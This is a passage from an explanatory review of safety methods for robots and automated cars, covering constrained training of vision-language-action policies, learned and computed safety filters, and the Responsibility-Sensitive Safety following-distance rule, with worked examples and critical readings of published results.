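Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a physical robot. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it did in simulation, but they give no rates. To get it working, they used a separate vision model to convert camera images into object positions and tuned the simulator to match the robot's movements. For a different robot, at least the simulator would need to be tuned again.

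### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retested SafeVLA under a stricter rule that counts an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal with no violations. On the finding task, SafeVLA scored 59% with an average safety cost of 1.82. In the original SafeVLA paper, it completed 86.5% of such tasks at almost the same safety cost. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many of the completed runs included a violation.

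ShieldVLA replaces the price on average cost with an estimate of whether the robot can still stay safe. It assigns each moment a margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. Leaving out a discount for distant events, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ].

Suppose driving on through a narrow gap would give margins of 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7. The minimum is −0.1, so this route leads to a collision even though the average is positive. If turning away would give 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.3, and the state is still safe because at least one route avoids a collision.

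A neural network called a critic learns to estimate this value for each camera image and proposed action. During training, if the critic scores the policy's action above a small threshold, as it might in the middle of an empty room, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise the update uses only the critic and adjusts the action to raise its score. Tayal and Nambi compared this switch with applying the same critic as an ordinary penalty everywhere. On one navigation task, the safe success rate was 54% with the switch and 33% with the penalty.

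The critic needs a margin for every frame. Labelling them by hand would be laborious, so a vision-language model answers a fixed set of questions about each image. For the navigation robot, the questions cover how near the closest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards an obstacle (4), whether it is touching one (5), how well it can see the obstacle (2), and how much room it has to manoeuvre (3). People chose the weights. A simple statistical model then calibrates the weighted total against a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

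| Simulated environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, finding | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, finding and picking up | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

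Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% and a gain of 13 percentage points in success. The success figure matches these results, but the cost figure looks a little high, since the five reductions average about 47% and the summed cost fell by 55%. The improvement is substantial either way, though even the best result leaves about a third of episodes unfinished or unsafe.

The contribution of the vision-language labels is less clear. Replacing them with a plain collision flag reduced safe success from 54% to 31% for the wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% for the arm, but it also lowered the cost for both. For finding and picking up, the flag raised safe success from 49% to 60%, at a higher cost.

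Tetteh and Fleming's results are a reason to be careful with such labels. They added scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, to constrained training for simulated cars. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest. The improvement in dense traffic may come partly from timid driving, because 28.6% of the dense-traffic episodes with CLIP had no cost and hardly any reward, up from 5.2% without it. In a separate racing simulation, they found no sign that the scores changed just before a collision. ShieldVLA uses a larger model and more specific questions, so it may well do better, but a drop in cost alone wouldn't prove that its labels predict danger.

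ShieldVLA coped better than SafeVLA with changed visuals. New colours raised SafeVLA's cost on the wheeled robot from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8, though new colours and lighting together raised ShieldVLA's to 10.7. Tayal and Nambi attribute this robustness to the critic, which gives lower scores when it is uncertain and so steers the robot towards recovery sooner. But the critic steers the policy only during training and the robot runs without it afterwards, so the measured robustness still has no convincing explanation.

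### Learning from safe demonstrations

A simpler method, used in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to train the policy only on demonstrations of safe behaviour. People marked a few key gripper positions for each task, such as where to grasp and where to let go. A motion planner, given the exact location of every obstacle, then computed collision-free paths between them. People screened the results, leaving 19,664 demonstrations across 40 tasks. Eight vision-language-action models learned from these by imitation, with no cost signal or multiplier.

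The tasks form four groups, each with three tiers of difficulty, and the researchers kept the hardest tier out of the training data. An episode succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety constraint. The following results are for three of the stronger models, with tiers ordered from easiest to hardest.

| New in the withheld tier | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
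| Orientation of the object to grasp | 78.7% → 35.3% | 50.0% → 1.3% | 64.7% → 19.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 84.7% → 83.3% | 68.0% → 68.7% | 74.7% → 73.3% |
| Shapes of tabletop obstacles | 58.0% → 56.7% | 65.3% → 40.0% | 55.3% → 52.7% |
| Human hands and what they hold | 55.3% → 51.3% | 61.3% → 42.7% | 50.7% → 50.0% |

For π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, avoiding unfamiliar obstacles was barely harder than avoiding familiar ones, but grasping an object at an unfamiliar angle was much harder. OpenVLA-OFT performed worse with both unfamiliar obstacles and unfamiliar angles. When researchers removed all the obstacles, π0.5 went straight to its target, so it had apparently learned to respond to obstacles and not just memorised the detours in the demonstrations.

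Success rates count collisions together with other failures, so the collision rates for π0.5 are more informative. On the easiest tabletop tier, it collided in 2.7% of episodes. Unfamiliar objects raised that to 3.3%, and rearranging the familiar ones raised it to 6.3%. It succeeded in only 58% of the original episodes, so most of its failures involved no collision. In those, the arm paused, ran out of time or picked up the wrong bowl when two looked similar.

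π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes on the withheld tier with human hands, a rate that would be unacceptable in a kitchen. When trained on a tenth as many demonstrations, it collided in 12.7%, so extra data of the same kind helped only modestly. The planner, which had the exact positions of everything in the scene, never collided and succeeded 87% of the time.

### Relying on the policy's own generalisation

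Hu and colleagues wanted AEGIS to impose a limit at run time, objecting that a trained robot's behaviour otherwise depends on the probabilities its model outputs. SafeVLA's trouble with repainted walls supports their objection. A barrier's formula doesn't change with the colour of the walls, although the vision system that feeds it may perform worse.

*SafeDojo* (2026) makes the opposite case, that barrier filters need precise shapes and calibrated cameras, which robots in open-ended settings rarely have. It instead trains the policy inside a learned video model that predicts what the cameras would see, so the robot can practise without hitting anything. A second network predicts the chance of contact, which the training constrains. On the SafeLIBERO scenes it had trained on, where obstacles are near the target, this method beat the best of six alternatives, including AEGIS and SafeVLA, by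 8.25 percentage points in safe success. *SafeDojo* claims only to be competitive with the best method that trains without such a video model when obstacles are farther along the arm's path, a setting it had not trained on.

Training has a clearer advantage with hazards that are easy to detect afterwards but hard to compute in advance. A simulator can record that a knife fell after the robot bumped the table, while a barrier function for that hazard would require a model of how the table shakes and how the knife is balanced. Training also has this advantage with an obstacle that has dropped out of view, which a filter can guard against only if its map still includes it. For plain collisions, especially with people, a trained policy's lack of any run-time limit is a serious weakness. Cui and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view, because they added a barrier-function correction when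 they moved to a physical robot.

Safety training still depends on specifications written by hand. SafeVLA uses five hand-written checks, along with a list of dangerous equipment and limits that were also set by hand. ShieldVLA needs different questions for different robots. The household robot's questions follow SafeVLA's five hazards, while the arm has two of its own about closeness and overlap. In *LIBERO-Safety*, people chose the hazards, marked the key positions and screened the demonstrations. The training algorithms carry over to new tasks much more easily than these specifications do.

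Fan and colleagues show what a reusable specification might look like. Their software tags each task and uses the tags to decide which limits apply. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle. A new task built from familiar kinds of motion needs only new tags, but a new kind of hazard needs a new rule.

They also used the limits to train a policy. From 1,600 of π0.5's own runs on one set of tabletop tasks, they made 607 pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, and task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used the same tasks from new starting positions, so it doesn't show whether the preference would carry over to other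 tasks.

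## Learned safety filters on new robots and new tasks

A barrier filter needs a formula for the hazard, and a trained policy has no separate limit at run time. A learned safety filter keeps the run-time limit but learns from data which situations are dangerous. This suits hazards that people recognise easily but can't easily write down, such as a bag about to spill its contents. However, what the filter has learned may not hold for a different robot, room or task, a problem that a formula mostly avoids.

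### A value function as a filter

Many of these filters use at run time the kind of value that ShieldVLA's critic estimates during training, which is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible. With h(s) as the margin in state s and f(s, a) as the state that action a leads to, the value V(s) satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

If a gripper is 4 centimetres from a glass and h is that distance in centimetres, then h = 4. If one action leads to a state worth 2 and another to a state worth −1, the better action gives V = min{4, 2} = 2, and the robot can still avoid the glass. If every action led to a state with a negative value, V would be negative before the gripper had touched anything.

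The filter uses a related function, Q(s, a), which estimates the value if the robot takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. In the switching version, Q is the monitor, and the fallback is a second learned policy trained to keep the value high.

Calculating V exactly is practical only for systems with a few variables, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. A latent filter therefore uses a neural network called an encoder to compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, and reinforcement learning estimates Q from those numbers.

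### Why a yes-or-no classifier makes a poor barrier

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, used a latent filter on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A classifier supplied h, so nobody had to write a formula for spilling. People labelled the training images as spilled or not spilled, which is far easier than scoring how close each image is to a spill.

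Such a classifier can be accurate and still make a poor barrier, because its output barely changes until the spill. A barrier filter allows a movement only if the next value is at least a set fraction of the current one, say 0.85. If every state short of a spill scores about 1, the filter allows risky lifts as well as careful ones until the last moment. With a gradual score, a risky lift might lower the value from 0.8 to 0.5, and a sideways slide might lower it to 0.75. The filter would reject the lift, because 0.5 is below 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and allow the slide.

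Nakamura and colleagues kept the yes-or-no labels but changed the training to penalise steep changes in the output between safe and failed examples. They also proved an upper bound on V's steepness that grows in proportion to h's, so under their assumptions a smooth h is enough for a smooth V. The bound doesn't rule out getting a good V from a steep h, so the case against the plain classifier depends on the experiments.

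On the physical arm, they ran each version 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smoothed h | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed h | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, though zero spills in 60 trials is still compatible with a true spill rate of nearly 5%. Smoothing let a filter guide the arm to a better grasp instead of stopping it.

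The filter also depended on the task policy, which generated half of the filter's training runs so that Q would be accurate for the actions the policy was likely to propose. In a separate lifting test, a version trained without those runs spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

### One filter for five robots

The bag filter was built for one arm and one hazard. In *CrossSafe* (September 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a single value function and a single safe policy across several robot bodies. They reasoned that recognising an obstacle is much the same problem for any robot, while the safe response depends on the body. For example, two arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows pass through different spaces.

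CrossSafe represents a robot as a list with one entry, or token, for each moving link, so the same network can handle arms with different numbers of joints. An existing robot model, HoloBrain-0, supplies the basic tokens and a three-dimensional encoding of the scene. CrossSafe adds each link's velocity, orientation, place in the chain of joints, and position relative to the base as a fraction of the arm's reach. Most of this added information comes from the robot's standard description file and joint readings. For each link, the network weights patches of the scene partly by their distance and direction from that link. To evaluate an action, CrossSafe estimates where every link would move, scores each link, and combines the scores into a value close to the lowest one.

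Failure was still defined by hand. During training, the simulator computed h as the distance from the obstacle to the robot or anything it held, approximating the robot's body with spheres.

The five robots each had two arms and performed five simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. A drinks box stood in the way, and the planner that controlled the arms did not account for it. Each of five filters was trained on four robots and then tested on the fifth. Every robot attempted every task 50 times with each filter.

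| Robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, robot in training | Collisions, robot held out | Task success, no filter → held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% → 30.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 24.0% → 4.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% | 37.2% → 38.8% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 40.4% → 45.2% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 26.8% → 29.2% |
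| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% | 32.2% → 29.4% |

The filter transferred to some degree, but a robot that hits the box in half its episodes isn't safe. On Piper, the filter made collisions slightly more common. Aloha-AgileX completed only about 2% of its tasks under the filters that gave it 13.3%, the figure that looks best in the table. Two robots did better when held out of training than when included, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

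Franka-Panda is the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six. The filter reduced its collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%, but removing the added link features, the distance weighting or both pushed the rate above the unfiltered level. Averaged over all five held-out robots, however, the version with neither addition collided in 51.5% of episodes, only slightly more than the full system.

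Tabbara and colleagues also trained a separate filter for each robot. On the robots they were trained for, the separate filters had a lower collision rate than the joint filters (37.6% against 39.8%) but completed fewer tasks (18.7% against 23.7%). On unfamiliar robots, the joint filters had collisions in fewer episodes (49.8% against 54.4%), but that gap is smaller than the typical variation between filters of the same kind. The joint filters also started with four times as many recorded runs, so the benefit may come partly from more data and not only from more varied robot bodies.

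The filter was not trained on the held-out robots, but HoloBrain-0 may have been trained on them earlier, which would make the transfer look easier than it is. CrossSafe has not yet been tested on physical robots.

### Recomputing the safe region for each body

A filter can also adapt to a new body without learning anything about safety. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), first released as Any-Body Guard, computes a new safe region at every step from the robot's geometry. It samples about a thousand sets of joint angles near the current pose and uses a simulator to check each for collisions. It then cuts away the parts of the region that contain collisions and samples again until a statistical test passes. If the policy's action might leave the region, the filter shortens the movement but keeps its direction.

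With the settings Beaudin and colleagues used, a region that passes has at most a 0.5% chance of containing more than 2% unsafe joint positions by volume. This guarantee applies to the region as a whole, so to extend it to a particular action, they assume that actions are spread evenly over the region. A policy heading straight for an obstacle would violate that assumption, and they add samples around the intended movement to reduce the risk.

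In simulation, a Franka arm picking a can out of clutter was in collision for 31.3% of time steps without the filter and about 0.04% with it, but task success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. On a physical xArm7 without the filter, an image-based policy hit something in all 25 runs with an obstacle. Adding the filter reduced this to none in 25 runs, while success fell from 52% to 44%. The researchers kept the main settings the same for both arms, but adjusted the maximum joint movement and added a margin on the physical robot.

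For avoiding collisions with objects whose shape and position are known, this approach has a much stronger record than CrossSafe, although the tests differ. But it needs a model of every relevant object, while CrossSafe works from depth cameras. It also assumes that obstacles don't move between updates. Beaudin and colleagues say that handling spills and moving people would require new, fast ways to check for violations. A learned filter has more potential in those cases, but CrossSafe was tested only with a stationary box.

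### More obstacles and larger spaces

In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) tested whether learned safety carries over to more crowded surroundings. They used a learned barrier to train a navigation policy and then removed the barrier, so the policy runs without a filter. The policy controls a simulated point robot, car or small drone using distance readings from nearby surfaces.

The point robot and the car trained in a square with 4-unit sides and 8 obstacles, or 0.5 obstacles per square unit. There, the point robot avoided collisions in 100% of episodes and the car in 97.9%. Chauhan and Garg then raised the density to 0.75 and 1 and enlarged the square to 6 units a side, so the hardest setting had 36 obstacles. Safety generally fell as the density rose, and tended to be lower in the larger square at the same density.

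A longer trip through more clutter has more chances to go wrong, so some decline would occur even if the policy handled each obstacle as well as before. The results don't show how much the learned behaviour itself deteriorated. A separate test with the point robot shows a clearer limit: safety stayed at 100% when the robot moved up to 20% faster or slower than in training, but fell to 90.6% when its motion was randomly disturbed and to 54.2% when those disturbances were doubled.

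### Constraints that don't fit a new task

One experiment shows why a new task can be harder for a learned safety filter to handle than a new robot. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, inferred rules from an expert agent's behaviour. Their method treats any speed, acceleration or distance to a hazard outside the range seen in the expert's runs as a violation. They then trained new agents under those rules.

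In the Goal task, a simulated robot drives to a target, and in the Push task, it pushes a box to the target. The robot must avoid hazards in both, so a rule that covers only hazards should work for either task. The results below are for the simpler of two robots, with cost measured against the true constraints.

| Rules learned on | Agent trained on | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
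| Push | Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push | Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Goal | Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The Goal rules were too lax for Push and doubled the cost. The Push rules were so strict that the agent hardly ever reached its goal. A likely reason is that the method can't distinguish actions the expert avoided because they were dangerous from actions the expert had no reason to take.

Moving rules between robots on the same task worked better, but not reliably. With rules from a car-like robot, the simpler robot earned a reward of 12.2 on Goal, close to the 13.9 it earned with its own. The car-like robot's reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9 when it used the simpler robot's rules.

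Later filters avoid part of this problem by learning from direct evidence of failure. A label for spilled sweets means the same thing whatever the robot was trying to do. But a filter's estimate of which actions lead to a spill still depends on the actions in its training data, as the bag experiment showed. CrossSafe trained and tested its filters on the same five tasks, so it doesn't show whether they would work on new ones.

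A month earlier, the CrossSafe team had addressed changing requirements more directly. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) gave a single filter a written constraint along with the camera images, so that a user could change the constraint without retraining. They report fewer violations, but the filter transferred only partially to constraints absent from training, even though these belonged to families it had trained on.

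### What statistical calibration restores

Replacing a written barrier with a learned one loses the proof of safety. The learned value may be wrong in situations that were rare in training, and the filter will still approve an action if the estimate is high enough. Training can also reduce how far ahead the filter accounts for collisions. CrossSafe runs at 25 steps a second and applies a discount factor of 0.9 at each step, so a collision one second away has about 7% of the weight of an immediate one. The value can therefore stay positive even when that collision is already unavoidable.

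*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) restores a limited statistical guarantee. After each step, its algorithm uses the new observation to recalculate the value of the action just taken. It records an error if the original estimate exceeded the new value by more than an allowance, which it sets from past overestimates. The algorithm adds this allowance to the threshold for switching to the safe policy, so a run of errors makes the filter stricter.

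The algorithm adjusts a working error rate α_t by

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target rate, λ sets the size of the adjustment, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t means a larger allowance. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01, so the two balance at one error in every five steps. If α_t starts at 0.2, the error rate over 1,000 steps must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%.

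In a simulated driving task, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 of every 1,000 steps in states that the value function rated unsafe. The adaptive version with a 20% target cut that to 36, and the car reached about as many goals (1.20 per run against 1.16). Without any filter, the car spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in such states but reached 5.92 goals per run, about five times as many as with either filter.

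The guarantee limits how often the value function overestimates safety compared with its own estimate one step later, not how often the robot crashes. If the function treats a glass bowl as empty space both before and after a step, the two estimates agree and the algorithm records no error. Huriot and colleagues measured failure using the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which would expose this mistake as the robot got close. A robot that had to learn that measure from camera images could miss the bowl in both estimates.

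## A formal following-distance rule for cars

Following another car safely is an easier problem than operating a robot arm safely in a kitchen. The main hazard is straight ahead and the physics of braking is well understood, so people can write out the whole constraint without learning any of it from data. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

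"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a formal rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), because test driving can't provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to its planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed, would require repeating the testing. RSS instead limits what the planner may do. It is much smaller than a complete hand-written planner, and it works the same way whether the planner is learned or coded.

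### Deriving the minimum gap

In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as possible. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ, then brakes gently until it stops. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r and b_f their braking rates, and a the rear car's acceleration.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop. The front car needs only v_f²/(2b_f). The minimum gap is the difference:

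d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and reaches 21.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the required gap is only about 24 metres.

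The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, because the gap then keeps shrinking until both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car closes in by 2.4 metres before its better brakes take effect. Koopman and colleagues added a second condition for such cases.

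When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In a safety filter, the gap formula would be the monitor and braking would be the fallback. A similar formula sets a minimum sideways distance, and under RSS a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short.

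### What the rule guarantees

A car that always makes the proper response never rear-ends the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f or roll backwards. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous episode begins at a safe gap, and the response ends it without a collision, either at a safe gap or with the rear car stationary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows all the RSS rules, but in real traffic, not everyone does.

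The proof gives no protection if a parameter is wrong. Suppose the rear car keeps the 24-metre gap, which assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². In the worst case above, it hits the stopped front car at about 45 km/h. Koopman and colleagues list many ways the braking assumptions can be wrong, including overheated brakes and water on the brake discs. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. The front car can also slow down faster than assumed, for example by hitting a boulder that has just fallen onto the road.

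Like the robot arm's barrier, the rule assumes that its measurements, here the gap and the speeds, are correct. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is really 20, the required gap comes out about 5 metres too short. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the rule can't protect a car that doesn't detect the one in front at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object and aiming for a very low probability of error.

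### Fault and crashes

RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its five rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever that won't cause another one. A road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response.

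RSS aims to keep a car from ever causing a crash, which is a weaker goal than keeping it out of every crash. A car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it, and it could only avoid that risk by staying off the road. RSS also allows a car to make assumptions that are sometimes false. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car with a green light may assume the pedestrian will keep waiting and continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake. If the car is already too close to stop, it could hit the pedestrian without being responsible under RSS.

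Some crashes have no clear culprit under RSS. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop or swerve in time. It isn't at fault, because under RSS it could assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance, and the car that swerved wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring cars to leave enough room to stop for a hidden stationary vehicle, which at 30 metres per second, with braking at 10 m/s², would take a gap of 45 metres. They rejected this requirement because highway drivers often keep a much smaller gap.

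A company's cars could therefore be in crashes that a more cautious driver would have avoided, and the company could still report no at-fault crashes under RSS. The fifth rule reduces this problem by requiring the car to take evasive action, but only when a safe manoeuvre is available. Responsibility under RSS is also separate from legal liability and from specific traffic laws, such as those on stopping for school buses.

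### A portable formula with local parameters

The braking formula is the same everywhere, but somebody has to choose its parameters for each setting. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests conservative starting values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to drone recordings of German motorways. It set the rear car's braking so that the required gap would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which is half the speed in km/h, expressed in metres. At 100 km/h its parameters give a gap of about 48 metres, close to the rule's 50, whereas Intel's give about 104.

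| Parameters | Response time | Rear acceleration | Rear braking | Front braking | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, gentle braking | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| Worked example, firmer braking | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| Matched to the German rule of thumb | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| Intel's starting values | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66 m |

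The need for a usable rule can shape its assumptions, as the sideways parameters show. Intel considers two 2-metre-wide cars side by side in 3-metre lanes, each half a metre from the lane line. With a 2-second response time, the cars can pass without triggering the rule only if it assumes that neither accelerates sideways at more than about 0.2 m/s². The German motorway study assumed up to 1.5 m/s². Intel acknowledges that cars can accelerate sideways much faster than 0.2 m/s², so a sudden swerve would break the assumption.

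Other researchers have extended the formula beyond ordinary driving. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses it to space air taxis flying in single file. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any network delay would lengthen the response time, and an extra tenth of a second adds almost 4 metres to the 43-metre gap.

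### Tests on recorded traffic

*AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) describes how Intel fitted the parameters to three hours of recordings from Los Angeles freeways, covering more than 30,000 vehicles. An optimiser searched for values that brought the RSS gap as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept, with constraints based on the 0.15% of cases that involved hard braking. The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, an assumed value for an automated car. This change shortens the gap by at least 28 metres at 20 metres per second. Fitting to human behaviour makes the rule compatible with local traffic, but it may build in a local habit of following too closely.

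*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence on both safety and efficiency. The study simulated how two standard speed controllers with RSS built in would have behaved in 6,146 car-following episodes from recorded driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe.

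Hassanin and colleagues considered the original rule too conservative, so they also tested a modified version. It replaces the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and adds a small gap for when the cars are stationary. The modified rule gave higher average speeds and smaller gaps. It also raised the minimum time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. Averaged over most of the near-crashes, this minimum rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. The near-crashes left out of these averages may have been the hardest. The efficiency results describe individual cars following a leader, so they don't show how a road full of such cars would flow.

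### Agreeing on reasonable assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The engineering association IEEE took a step in that direction with its standard 2846, published in 2022, which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when building a safety model. The standard isn't tied to RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. A driver could assume that the pedestrian might jump out at any moment, or could consider what experience suggests is reasonably foreseeable.

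The assumptions are bounds, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, and developers still need numbers for them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive some, and IEEE (2024) published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on choosing values, updating them as a situation develops and validating them. The standards now separate the formula from its parameters. According to the IEEE working group's page, 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE approved an amendment to 2846 in 2025.

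Mobileye still uses RSS. In June 2026, Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* named it as one of two main safety frameworks for its robotaxis. The other includes an independent layer that checks every driving decision. Mobileye plans to open its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, and in September 2026 it reported that its driving system accounted for more than 60% of valid German permits for testing highly automated vehicles. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't measure how much RSS contributes to safety. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* also lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard based on the model.

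### Caution and the flow of traffic

A car with cautious parameters may be safe but obstruct everyone else. If 5-metre cars travel at 20 metres per second and all keep the minimum gap, a lane can carry about 2,500 cars an hour when that gap is 24 metres, 1,500 when it is 43 metres, and only about 1,000 with Intel's starting values. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that the long gaps under RSS reduce traffic efficiency. Intel accepts that a car cannot join dense traffic if the braking assumed for the front and rear cars differs greatly.

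Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated that if a car assumed the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving vehicle as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They want RSS to produce agile driving and think regulators should settle the trade-off in choosing its parameters. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye also proposed a version for assisting human drivers, with a different braking pattern that it expects most drivers to find mild. The formal guarantee still holds only if everyone complies.

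Another response is to remove unnecessary caution. Intel calculates that a car in town at 50 km/h, with a 2-second response time, needs a gap of about 40 metres if it holds its speed and about 80 if it might accelerate at 4 m/s². The longer gap allows for the car reaching almost 80 km/h before it brakes, so Intel suggests capping the assumed speed at the speed limit. It decided against shortening the gap when no acceleration is planned, partly because a car can still speed up on a slope. The modified rule tested in Shanghai carries more of that risk, since a car that wasn't accelerating a moment ago may be accelerating now.

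Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own parameters, and proving safety within each one. They calculate gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a half-second response time. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is about 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g, a gap of 40.5 metres is enough. If the rear car might be on ice, with braking as low as 0.05 g, the gap must be 695 metres. Using the icy value all year would make the car useless. With separate categories, developers could start with a slow, cautious car and allow shorter gaps as they validate each category.

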